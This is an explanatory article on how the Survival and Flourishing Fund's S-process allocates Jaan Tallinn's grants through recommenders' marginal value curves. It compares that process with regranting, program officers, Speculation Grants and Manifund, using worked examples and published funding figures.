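# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process compared with other ways of making grants

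## How the S-process turns several people's estimates into grants

The S-process, short for "Simulation Process", is a procedure for giving away one person's money on the advice of several others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses it to recommend grants, mostly to organisations that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and other threats to humanity's long-term survival. In recent rounds the only funder has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. For each round, a small group of recommenders reads the applications and estimates how much good each applicant could do with more money. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend a share of Tallinn's budget and adds up the results to produce a list of recommended grants.

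Like many large donors, Tallinn has more money than time. He cannot investigate every applicant, so he has to decide whose judgment to rely on, and how much. Other funders have approached this problem differently. In regranting, a funder gives outside individuals their own budgets and screens their grants only lightly. Program officers are paid specialists at a foundation who each find, investigate and propose grants in one field. Quadratic funding matches donations in a way that rewards the number of donors to a project more than the size of their gifts. An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project, which a funder may buy once the results are known.

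### A round, step by step

SFF's staff and the funder list candidate recommenders and invite some of them. In the second round of 2021, Tallinn looked for people with a range of outlooks, mixed newcomers with past recommenders, and made part of the selection at random. The group changes from round to round, so an applicant who reapplies a year later will probably have different recommenders.

The recommenders first go through the full list of applications, mark the ones they want to investigate and declare conflicts of interest. Their colleagues vote on whether each conflict is serious enough for recusal. A recused recommender may answer questions about the applicant but stays out of the discussion and cannot direct money to it. The 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, according to the organisers' reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by one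 of that round's recommenders. The organisers asked each recommender to skim every proposal and form an opinion on at least 50.

An opinion here means a curve. In the 2021 version of the software, a recommender had three settings for each applicant:

1. the value of the first dollar;
2. the amount of money beyond which another dollar would do no good at all;
3. the shape of the line between those two points, which could run straight, bow outward or sag.

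Together they make a marginal value function (SFF also says "marginal utility function"), which shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant has already received. If the function is a straight line that starts at *v* for the first dollar and reaches zero at *L* dollars, then after *x* dollars the next one is worth *v* × (1 − *x*/*L*). The value of a grant is the area under the curve up to the size of the grant. A line that bows outward suits an applicant who could use most of the money almost as well as the first part of it. A line that bows inward suits an applicant with a single urgent need and little use for money beyond it. The developers planned to let recommenders draw any falling curve, and the software still rules out curves that rise.

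The 2021 list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold". Recommenders could put a value on "hold" if they thought keeping the money was worth more than funding the remaining applicants, and any money allocated to "hold" went back to the funder for later rounds.

The recommenders then discuss the applicants. In 2021 they held four meetings of several hours each, one of them optional, and voted on which discussions were worth having. The software flags the applicants on which their curves differ most. Recommenders can read one another's notes, question applicants directly, and change their numbers as often as they like until the last meeting ends. They don't vote on the grants themselves and don't need to agree.

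While the recommenders evaluate applicants, Tallinn, as the funder, evaluates the recommenders. He can read their notes and go through recordings of their discussions. He draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much the first dollar that person directs is worth and how quickly the value declines as they direct more. The recommenders therefore don't know their budgets during the round, and have to get the whole curve roughly right for each applicant, not just the point where they expect funding to stop. In the second round of 2021, the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least, excluding money allocated to "hold".

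Once all the curves are in, a program allocates the funder's money $1,000 at a time. It assigns each $1,000 to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and then to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. The program then moves $1,000 along the funder's curve for that recommender. It does the same to every recommender's curve for that applicant, because the applicant now has more money no matter who supplied it. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out. Because the program runs quickly, the funder can try many ways of dividing trust among the recommenders and compare the resulting grants, which is where the word "simulation" comes from.

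The result is a set of recommendations to the funder, who can make final adjustments to the amounts and can also make grants that were not recommended.

### Two recommenders and three applicants

This invented example shows the effect of turn-taking. Recommenders A and B have $200,000 each, the applicants are X, Y and Z, and all the curves are straight lines.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's curve | 10, falling to 0 at $400,000 | 6, falling to 0 at $300,000 | 0 |
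| B's curve | 8, falling to 0 at $200,000 | 0 | 4.5, falling to 0 at $300,000 |
| Grant if A and B take turns | $197,000 | $47,000 | $156,000 |
| Grant if the average of their curves decides | $247,000 | $109,000 | $45,000 |

(The amounts are rounded, so the last row comes to slightly more than $400,000.)

At first both recommenders fund X. Once X has $87,500, its next dollar is worth 4.5 to B, the same as Z's first dollar, so B funds only Z from then on. A continues to fund only X until it has $160,000. X's next dollar is then worth 6 to A, the same as Y's first, and A starts splitting money between X and Y. By the end, A has given about $153,000 to X and $47,000 to Y, and B has given $44,000 to X and $156,000 to Z.

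If the program instead averaged the two curves for each applicant and used the averages to allocate the whole $400,000, A's zero for Z would count as much as B's 4.5, so the value of Z's first dollar would drop to 2.25. The value of Y's first dollar would also drop, from 6 to 3, but it would still be higher than Z's. Z would get $45,000, less than a third of what it gets when A and B take turns.

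Part of the reason is that, under turn-taking, A's indifference doesn't affect B's $200,000. A second effect is at least as large. If B were the only recommender and had $200,000, B would give about $118,000 to X and only about $82,000 to Z. Because A is also funding X, B can stop funding it early and give Z nearly twice as much. Each recommender's money shifts toward the things that only that recommender values, since the others fund the shared favourites.

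The funder's curves also affect the grants. If Tallinn trusted A with $250,000 and B with $150,000, and the program gave them money in that proportion throughout, X would get about $215,000, Y $68,000 and Z $117,000.

Because the recommenders take turns, they also don't need to agree on a unit. If B doubled all of B's numbers in the table, B's order of preference at each step would stay the same, and so would the grants. A plain average would give B's preferences more weight, so several people's curves have to be put on a common scale before they are averaged.

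The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) that the list of recommended grants does not represent the recommenders' average opinion, because the system favours what at least one of them is excited to fund.

### Tracks, theme rounds and matching pledges

In 2024 SFF added a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated member of the group whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The organisers say the 2025 average was weighted to give each recommender equal influence, which deals with the problem of scale. The simulated recommender accounted for about 9% of the money recommended in 2024 and about 10% in 2025.

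The synthetic mean's allocations can look quite different from those of the human recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $919,000 for FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, including $676,000 from the synthetic mean. It lists $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit, with $1,561,000 from just three recommenders and nothing from the synthetic mean. These figures would fit a group in which many people liked FAR AI moderately and a few liked MIRI a great deal, but SFF does not publish the individual curves needed to check this.

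Those three people made up the Freedom Track, which SFF also added in 2024. SFF now divides its main round into three groups of recommenders. The Main Track has six members and the largest budget. The Freedom Track has three members, who look for work that prevents concentrations of authority and uses AI to strengthen people's freedom. The Fairness Track also has three, who look for uses of AI that empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag their proposals for the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track or both, but every eligible application goes to all twelve recommenders. An applicant's total is the sum of the recommended amounts from the three tracks and the synthetic mean.

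Recommenders have funded applications from outside their own tracks. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million. Applications that had flagged freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all the tracks combined, so the Freedom Track must have sent at least $2 million to applicants that had not flagged freedom. SFF says that funding across tracks made the distinctions between them less meaningful that year.

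For 2026 SFF added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment (research on technologies that would raise people's own abilities, especially intelligence). Tallinn funds these rounds too, but they are more separate than the tracks. Each has its own recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and only they read its applications.

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. An applicant can agree to receive some or all of its recommendation as a pledge to match gifts from other donors. It chooses the deadline and the matching rate, which ranges from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. To collect all of a $100,000 pledge at two to one, for example, an organisation has to raise $50,000 elsewhere. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who opted in, taking into account the outside money that their pledges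 would require. FAR AI's recommendation included a $719,000 pledge at the lowest rate, so it would have to raise nearly $2.9 million from other donors to claim the full amount. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025, so more than a quarter of the total depended on gifts from other donors.

### How much money, and how long it takes

The official figures for the last two completed years, and the organisers' estimates for 2026, are these, in millions of dollars:

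| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 11.78 | 14.97 | 10–20 |
| Freedom Track | 3.29 | 13.99 | 2–4 |
| Fairness Track | 2.26 | 1.80 | 2–4 |
| Synthetic mean | 1.69 | 3.58 | no separate estimate |
| Theme rounds | none | none | 6–12 |
| Total recommended | 19.01 | 34.33 | 20–40 |
| Total expected to go out | 19.86 | 34.92 | no separate estimate |

The last row is higher because some applicants had already received more through the early grants described below than the amount recommended for them in the round. The totals for both years exceeded SFF's predictions of $5 million to $15 million for 2024 and $10 million to $20 million for 2025, so the range for 2026 is a weak guide to what Tallinn will spend.

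The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a first round at the end of 2019 that distributed $2.01 million. S-process rounds from then through 2025 total about $146 million, including the conditional pledges, a separate 2024 round for AI hardware with built-in safeguards, and $9.62 million that a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised in 2023. The method has also begun to spread beyond SFF. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, drew on its earlier work with SFF's developers to build Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders can share evaluators and split the cost of grants. The platform's first round has been decided.

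A round takes six to eight months. For the main round of 2026, applications closed on April 22, and SFF promised recommendations in September, with payments to follow before the end of the year. Applications for the theme rounds closed between June 10 and July 8, with recommendations due by the end of November and payments by the end of March 2027. In early December, after both announcement dates had passed, web searches found no published results for the main round or the theme rounds.

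### Speculation Grants

Half a year is a long time for an organisation with a payroll to wait for a grant. In 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF and Tallinn picked about 20 volunteers and gave them a combined budget of about $4 million for faster grants. By February 2025 there were about 40 of these "speculators", with about $20 million between them. Any one of them can approve a grant alone. Approval may come within a week of the request, but there is no fixed time for a decision. SFF says most payments take about a month after approval.

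An application also needs one of these grants to be sure of a place in a round of the main process, unless a recommender adds it by hand, which is rare. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, but that isn't the chance of getting a grant, because the figure leaves out applications that never reached a round. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, though many of the individual grants are small. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received $20,000 from a speculator in 2025 before it was recommended for $754,000 in the round.

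The speculator's grant is an advance on the later recommendation. If an applicant has already received *S* dollars this way and the round recommends *R*, Tallinn then pays *R* − *S*, or nothing if *S* is larger. SecureBio was therefore due another $734,000. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had already received $433,911 when the 2025 round recommended only $289,000, so it kept the $433,911 and got nothing more.

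The applicant cannot lose money by taking an early grant, but the speculator can lose influence, because the next round also decides how much each speculator can give away afterwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of an invented speculator called Alice, who never owns the money she directs. She starts with a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. SFF records an "impact future" in her name, a spreadsheet entry that will later become an addition to her budget.

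When the next round closes, the program uses the recommenders' curves to work out what those $50,000 were worth, measured against the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gave in the round. If Alice is also a recommender, the program removes her own estimates first. Tallinn chooses a total sum for refilling the speculators' budgets, and the program divides it among them in proportion to the value of their grants. If Alice's grant was worth 33,000 of the most valuable dollars, and Tallinn's sum is three times the total value of all the grants under review, she gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget becomes $249,000. The speculators' combined budget grows or shrinks depending on whether Tallinn's sum is larger or smaller than what they spent.

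A speculator who wants a bigger budget should therefore fund what the next group of recommenders will value, which she has to guess before knowing who they will be. But Alice may still spend her whole budget on things she expects the recommenders to dislike. She will then probably have less to give next time, and SFF warns that a grant the recommenders rate poorly can hurt the reputation of both the speculator and the applicant.

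## The case for the S-process and the objections of people who have used it

The main argument for the S-process is that an applicant needs to convince only one recommender. A committee that votes will usually reject projects its members disagree about. If a few great successes account for most of the good that grants do, some of those projects may be the best ones. Under the S-process, a recommender who believes in one of them can fund it even if everyone else is indifferent.

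The rule also saves work, because a project's money can come entirely from the one or two recommenders who looked into it, so nobody has to study every application closely. The recommenders also see one another's reasons before their numbers become final, and this can change minds. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, was a recommender in the second round of 2021. At first he thought that Ought, a nonprofit that built research tools on the language model GPT-3, would do harm, because its tools would speed up routine papers more than original thinking. After talking to people who thought more highly of it, he decided that it would probably do some good and stopped trying to dissuade the other recommenders. He still didn't want to fund it himself, but under the S-process that didn't reduce Ought's grant.

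One participant in earlier rounds has argued that recommenders also have less reason to be dishonest than in other systems. This follows partly from the design. A recommender in a program that averages scores can help a favourite by inflating its score and giving its rivals zeros, but when recommenders take turns, these tricks affect only the recommender's own share of the money.

### One champion or a consensus

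The recommenders' choices overlap less than one might expect. Of the 80 organisations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2024, 54 got money from only one of the three tracks and 23 from two or three. The remaining three got money only from the synthetic mean, the simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. These are the recommendations for four organisations in 2024 and 2025:

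| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research, 2024 | $639,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| MATS Research, 2025 | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project, 2024 | $71,000 | $352,000 | $0 | $82,000 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
| The Future Society, 2024 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $97,000 |
| The Future Society, 2025 | $0 | $336,000 | $0 | $0 |
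| MIRI, 2024 | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 |
| MIRI, 2025 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |

The zeros can have several causes besides disapproval. The tracks had different aims, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks had much less money than the Main Track. A recommender with a small budget may run out before reaching an applicant they like, or other recommenders may already have given that applicant enough.

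The Freedom Track, for example, allocated nothing to MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers. Zvi (2024), one of the track's three recommenders, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that he gave much less weight to programmes that bring new people into the field, because he thought money and time were scarcer than talent and expected other recommenders to rank such programmes highly. So the zero allocation probably came at least partly from his general view of priorities and his guess about what others would do.

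He was confident that donors should support MIRI, but its needs exceeded his budget and he thought it could make its case elsewhere. In 2025 the Freedom Track had more than four times as much money to direct and gave MIRI far more. The Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000 that year, possibly because two of its six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and so could not direct money to it.

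The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, is the kind of organisation a consensus rule would favour. In 2024, enough recommenders rated it moderately well for the synthetic mean to give it $97,000, but none of the twelve rated it highly enough to spend their own share on it. A year later, when the group was partly different, at least one recommender in the Freedom Track championed it.

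How enthusiastic a champion must be depends on how much money is available. In 2021 the group had $9.6 million, and Zvi thought that every recommender, if given sole control of it, would have returned a substantial part. So an applicant needed only one recommender who preferred the grant to keeping the money. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was higher, and Zvi ran out of money before funding everything in his top category.

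### Large requests and familiar names

Zvi's first objection in 2021 was that applicants could get more money by asking for more. By default, the value of each additional dollar to an applicant falls in a straight line, from *v* for the first dollar to zero at *L* dollars. The applicant gets money until its next dollar is worth *c*, the value of a dollar given elsewhere, so the grant is *L* × (1 − *c*/*v*). If the applicant persuades the recommender to double *L*, the grant doubles, even though the work is no better.

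His example was an organisation that could use $200,000 and had no plans beyond that. If a recommender entered $200,000 as the last useful dollar, and *c* was half of *v*, the organisation would get only $100,000. But if it came up with some use for another $200,000, such as not having to raise money the next year, the recommender could enter $400,000 and it would get $200,000. Recommenders could bend the line outward to get closer to the amount they wanted, but Zvi thought they fell well short of correcting the problem. He also worried that organisations would feel pressure to spend large grants quickly and grow beyond what they could do well, since a record of raising and spending money helps them raise more.

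SFF has fixed much of this. By 2024 recommenders could build a curve out of several straight pieces, which let them put a very high value on an applicant's first $100,000 and almost none on anything after it. After Zvi published his advice on how to get money from SFF, he also saw many requests for far more than the applicant had ever spent. He went through the list to mark down requests that seemed too big for the organisation. He still guesses that asking for a little more pays off on average, though much less than before.

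Zvi argued that recommenders' values were too close together, a related problem that the new curves don't solve. If recommenders had really tried to measure impact, he said, some values should have been tens or hundreds of times higher than others. Nobody entered such numbers in 2021, and he thought people were trying to look reasonable. Entering closer values moves money to weaker applicants. If X's first dollar is worth 100 times as much as Y's, then with straight-line curves X gets 99% of what it can use before Y gets anything. If the recommender instead enters 10 for X and 5 for Y, Y starts to get money when X is only half funded.

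Well-connected applicants also had an advantage. In 2021 most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, although SFF has no formal link with it. Insiders knew to apply. Recommenders were short of time, so they relied on what they or their friends already knew and gave familiar applicants the benefit of the doubt. Connections could also hurt an applicant. The group recused Zvi from evaluating Lightcone, and he believes this cost Lightcone a fair amount of money.

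Zvi tried to fix the problem by explaining the process in public and inviting outsiders to apply, and he brought in one applicant himself, but this didn't solve it. In 2024 he still felt most confident about projects that someone he trusted worked on or vouched for, or whose achievements he could check. He tried to correct for this but doubts that he did enough.

### Too little time

These shortcuts came from a lack of time. In 2021 the recommenders investigated only some applicants, usually with one person spending a few hours on each, and several grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more had very little research behind them. Most recommenders had other work and could not easily have doubled their hours.

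Zvi wanted SFF to hire investigators. They would look into every applicant before the round started, study the likely recipients of large grants in more depth, and put the key facts into a standard form. During the round they would answer questions, arrange calls and check the recommenders' notes for mistakes. He worried most that this would pull decisions toward whatever the investigators found easiest to assess, but he thought the extra depth would be worth it.

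The problem was worse in 2024. Recommenders had well over 100 applicants to assess in the same time as before, and each controlled roughly $1 million. "You are playing blitz chess," Zvi wrote. He read most applications once, glanced at some of the supporting documents and moved on. A promising applicant might get a call of 30 to 60 minutes. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped a little. The new requirement that applicants have a Speculation Grant had filtered out many weak applications, which raised the average quality but left more good ones to choose among.

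The tracks made it harder to share the work. Zvi could compare notes only with the two other Freedom Track recommenders, so he lost most of the benefit of what the other nine had learned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still requires recommenders only to skim most applications. That may be enough if each good project finds one informed champion, but an unfamiliar applicant has to catch someone's attention during the skim.

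### Leaving the favourites to others

The argument about honesty has an important exception. Recommenders can gain by hiding their support for a project that someone else will pay for.

In the earlier example, A and B have $200,000 each, both like X, and only B likes Z. If B falsely enters zero for X, all of B's money goes to Z. A is then the only one funding X and gives it $178,000 instead of $153,000, so X loses only about $19,000, while Z gains $44,000. The grants are now worth about 5% more by B's real curves and about 13% less by A's. If A does the same, X gets nothing, and the grants are worth less than half as much to each of them as if both had been honest.

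In 2021, Zvi saw many ways for recommenders to gain by misreporting their views. They could see an estimate of the final grants before the last meeting ended, and whoever paid for a grant that others also wanted had less left for other priorities. He nevertheless believed that everyone reported their views honestly. Recommenders had reason to be honest because Tallinn could follow their discussions, reduce the share of anyone who behaved badly, and decline to invite that person again.

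Some of this behaviour is honest. In 2024 Zvi put a low value on large grants to METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, because he expected it to raise plenty of money elsewhere. If he was right about the other donors, his curve was accurate. But if recommenders in three separate tracks all assume, without consulting each other, that a project will find money elsewhere, it can end up with too little even though everyone likes it.

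As a fix, Zvi proposed funding the shared choices before the recommenders start taking turns. In the example, if each controlled the full $400,000, A would give X about $267,000 and B would give it about $173,000. One way to apply his idea would be to pay X the smaller amount from the common budget and then divide the rest between A and B. This would raise X's final grant from $197,000 to about $216,000 but cut Z's from $156,000 to $114,000. The change would take money from projects that only one recommender strongly supports, which are the ones the S-process is most useful for. B could also still lie about X, though one person's lie would matter less in a group of six.

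The synthetic mean also gives shared choices some money that doesn't depend on any one person championing them, though its share of the budget is small.

### Harmful grants

A rule that needs only one supporter will also fund more harmful projects. Harmful actions are more likely when any one member of a group can take them alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project is harmful, but each recommender has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 47% with six recommenders and 72% with twelve.

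The same arithmetic favours an unusual project that really is good. If each of six recommenders has only a 10% chance of seeing its value, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will. So the case for the S-process depends a great deal on how much harm bad grants do. A few great successes can make up for many grants that only waste money, but the group needs some way to stop grants that would cause serious damage.

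Zvi generally thinks society blocks too many actions, but he thought the S-process blocked too few. The program treats a zero the same way whether a recommender entered it because the project seemed useless or because it seemed dangerous. He suggested letting people enter negative values that their colleagues could see. Each colleague would then decide how far to adjust their own values, distinguishing between being persuaded by the argument and merely deferring to the conclusion.

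The program can't easily go further and subtract the harm automatically. The recommenders' numbers have no common unit, so nobody can say whether one person's −5 should cancel another's +5. A recommender could also strategically enter a huge negative number to block a project. Zvi looked for a mathematical solution, but every version he tried created terrible incentives.

Recommenders relied heavily on persuasion in 2021. Several projects lost their prospective supporters after other recommenders called them harmful. The group could also have issued an ultimatum in an extreme case, but it never did.

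At first each recommender could also veto listing a grant publicly, though the applicant would still get the money. Zvi felt that he would have to veto one organisation's listing, because people would take a decision not to use the veto as an endorsement. Other recommenders felt the same, and they voted unanimously to give up the veto. SFF could then publish the grants without implying that everyone approved of them.

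SFF's recent lists use asterisks instead. One means that a recommender publicly disowned the grant, and two mean that at least two did. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, had two asterisks next to its $119,000, all from the Freedom Track. The 2025 list has two next to Ovelle Bio, a biotech company that was still recommended for $667,000. That included $108,000 from the synthetic mean, so the average of everyone's curves was high enough to add money despite the disavowals. If opponents can't enter values below zero, they can lower the average but can't make it negative.

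### Who is accountable to whom

The recommenders answer mainly to Tallinn, who helps choose them, sets their influence and can override the result. This may be enough accountability for him, since the money is his.

Outsiders know much less. Three of the six recommenders in 2021 stayed anonymous, as did six of the twelve in 2024 and three of the twelve in 2025. The lists break each recommendation down by track but not by person. They describe the purpose of nearly every grant as "general support" and give no reasons for the amounts. The asterisks don't show who objected or to what.

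Applicants do get feedback, according to Zvi. SFF also lets recommenders publish their own curves and notes if they keep their colleagues anonymous and protect applicants' privacy. When they do, applicants can respond. ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for feeding people after a global catastrophe, got less in 2021 than some recommenders had intended because they thought it had miscalculated the risk of nuclear war and failed to correct the mistake. They and ALLFED disagreed about whether an average of several annual estimates should stay fixed as peaceful years pass. If risks of 20% and 1% a year are equally likely, for example, the chance of war within a decade is 49%, but using their average of 10.5% for every year gives 67%.

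Zvi's writing about this led to an exchange with ALLFED that SFF's list of amounts could not have started. ALLFED replied that its estimate already accounted for the absence of nuclear war, and that a second correction would count the same evidence twice, though it later lowered the estimate.

SFF shares with other donors some of what its recommenders learn. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that the recommenders would have made if Tallinn had provided more money.

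### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

The other users of the S-process have close ties to SFF. Lightspeed Grants ran its 2023 round at the same time as SFF's, with different recommenders but a similar pool of applicants, and SFF says that Tallinn was the largest funder of both. The round showed that a second group could run the S-process, but left open whether a funder with no connection to SFF would choose it.

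Lightcone Commons may provide a better test, because it invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Oliver Habryka, who was a recommender with Zvi in 2021, runs the company behind it. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, he predicted about $20 million in grants in the first round and promised that nobody would have a veto over the recommendations, though funders can still decline to follow them. Zvi had taken part in four SFF rounds by the time he wrote *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, in which he welcomed the platform as a complement to SFF and said he would be one of the platform's first evaluators.

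According to Lightcone Commons, every donor wants to be the last to pay for a popular project, because if others fund it, that donor has more left for projects nobody else cares about. The platform tries to deal with this by splitting the cost of a shared grant in proportion to how much each funder is giving in the round. If one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, they pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a shared grant of $400,000. A funder can still save money by pretending not to be interested, as B did with X.

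Evaluators get 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, so someone who is allocated $1 million earns $20,000. This fee could pay for some of the hours that SFF's recommenders said they lacked, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what funders already want to support.

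## Giving individuals their own budgets: regrantors and program officers

An S-process recommender can fund a project that nobody else likes, but the project gets the money only at the end of a round. Regrantors get a budget, look for projects themselves, often among people they already know, and can recommend a grant as soon as they find one. The organisation that holds the money checks for legal problems, conflicts of interest and possible harm, but otherwise mostly defers to them. SFF's Speculation Grants work in much the same way, except that how much of a speculator's budget is restored depends on a later round.

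Program officers also choose grants one at a time, but they do it for a living, and they usually have to persuade a senior colleague that each grant is a good use of the money.

### How a program officer makes a grant

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures and also advises dozens of other donors. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator usually finds the candidate for a grant, has a first conversation and sends senior colleagues a short note. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator spends one to three months on the case, or four to six if it is complex, and takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time. One of the questions is what the candidate would do with grants of different sizes, which an S-process recommender has to answer with a curve.

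A longer write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and the leadership, who often decide within two weeks. An outside partner does the legal checks and pays the grant. It can still refuse, but over 99.5% of grants that reach this stage go through. In 2024, the median American nonprofit other than universities received its money 22 days after approval, while the median foreign university waited 76 days. For most grants, the investigator then asks for periodic updates, commonly every six months, and a new investigation takes place if the grant comes up for renewal.

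The organisation has since shortened this process for its AI and biosecurity grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an AI safety institute. They presumably chose a fast example, but a main-round applicant to SFF waits months.

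The best argument for program officers is that they stay long enough to watch a grantee for years, learn which of their earlier grants worked, and hear things that grantees wouldn't put in a public application. They can also notice that a field lacks an organisation it needs and find someone to start it. When a grant goes wrong, there is a specific person to ask about it. Coefficient Giving named the two grantmakers who recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, whereas SFF's lists don't show which recommender supported which grant.

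These benefits depend on officers having some freedom. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner argued for having few decision-makers, because a case that many people must understand can't rely on much specialist knowledge. Open Philanthropy made this a rule in 2017. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could be grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% needed only basic checks, so each officer had something close to a small regranting budget. Some senior staff still have discretionary pools of this kind.

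Program officers are short of time. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, but it says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations.

### The Future Fund's test

In 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the largest trial of regranting. It gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. At the launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said regrantors would have to come up with their own ideas, deal with the grantees and answer for the quality of their work. It would pay them according to how much they granted and how well, and any money they hadn't used after six months would return to the fund. The fund didn't publish the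 regrantors' names, so only it could hold them to account.

The fund ran an open call and made grants through its own staff in the same months. These are the figures it reported that summer:

| | Grants | Total | Average | In grants of $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $23 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 | $15 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $71 million |

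Of the three ways it made grants in 2022, the FTX Future Fund was most excited about regranting. Staff usually approved a regrant within 72 hours, after screening it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. One regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Leach's job offer from a law firm was about to expire. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it.

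Regrants also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. That figure excludes the regrantors' own hours, so regranting may not have taken less work overall. By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more money.

Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. They cited this as a sign that little money was being wasted. It also means that only about $6 million in regrants depended on deference. Since staff wouldn't have known about most of the projects, the regrantors' main contribution was probably finding them.

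The 80% figure is also very weak evidence about small grants. Eleven regrants made up $23 million of the $31 million, including $5 million for Ought, which Zvi, as an SFF recommender, had decided not to fund in 2021. The 110 smallest regrants came to about $2 million, so staff could have had doubts about all of them and still arrived at 80%.

The fund made all of these judgements itself, a few months into the trial, before most projects had results. It planned a more systematic review once the trial ended in October. Then FTX collapsed, and the whole team resigned on November 10, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. The team had only about six weeks to publish the review and doesn't seem to have done so.

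### Manifund and the grant to Timaeus

Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a funding website, began regranting in 2023 with much less money and much more openness. Most regrantors' budgets have been between $50,000 and $400,000. When a grant is urgent, Manifund can get the money into the recipient's bank account within a week (Manifund, 2025). It publishes the regrantor's name, the amount and the reasons for each grant, and refers people with sensitive projects to other funders. Manifund reserves the right to veto any grant but "will strongly defer" to the regrantor. Regrantors can fund their own projects, though these get more scrutiny.

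By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,000, less than a tenth of the Future Fund's average. Some of the smallest grants are the best evidence for regranting. In 2023 Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who was unsure whether even to ask for a desk and access to AI models for his experiments. The grant paid for five weeks of research, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

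Manifund's boldest claim is about Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, its first funding. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the regrant as if it had been an investment in a startup:

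1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, from all sources.
2. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's grant, its share is $32 million, or 53 times as much.
3. The regrantors' $143,000 would therefore have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of the whole regranting program so far.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with the other $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the base reduces the result from $7.6 million to about $5.15 million, slightly less than the program's budget. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' shares when a company sells more of itself. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself each year, three later rounds would have cut the regrantors' stake roughly in half, reducing the $7.6 million to $3.9 million.

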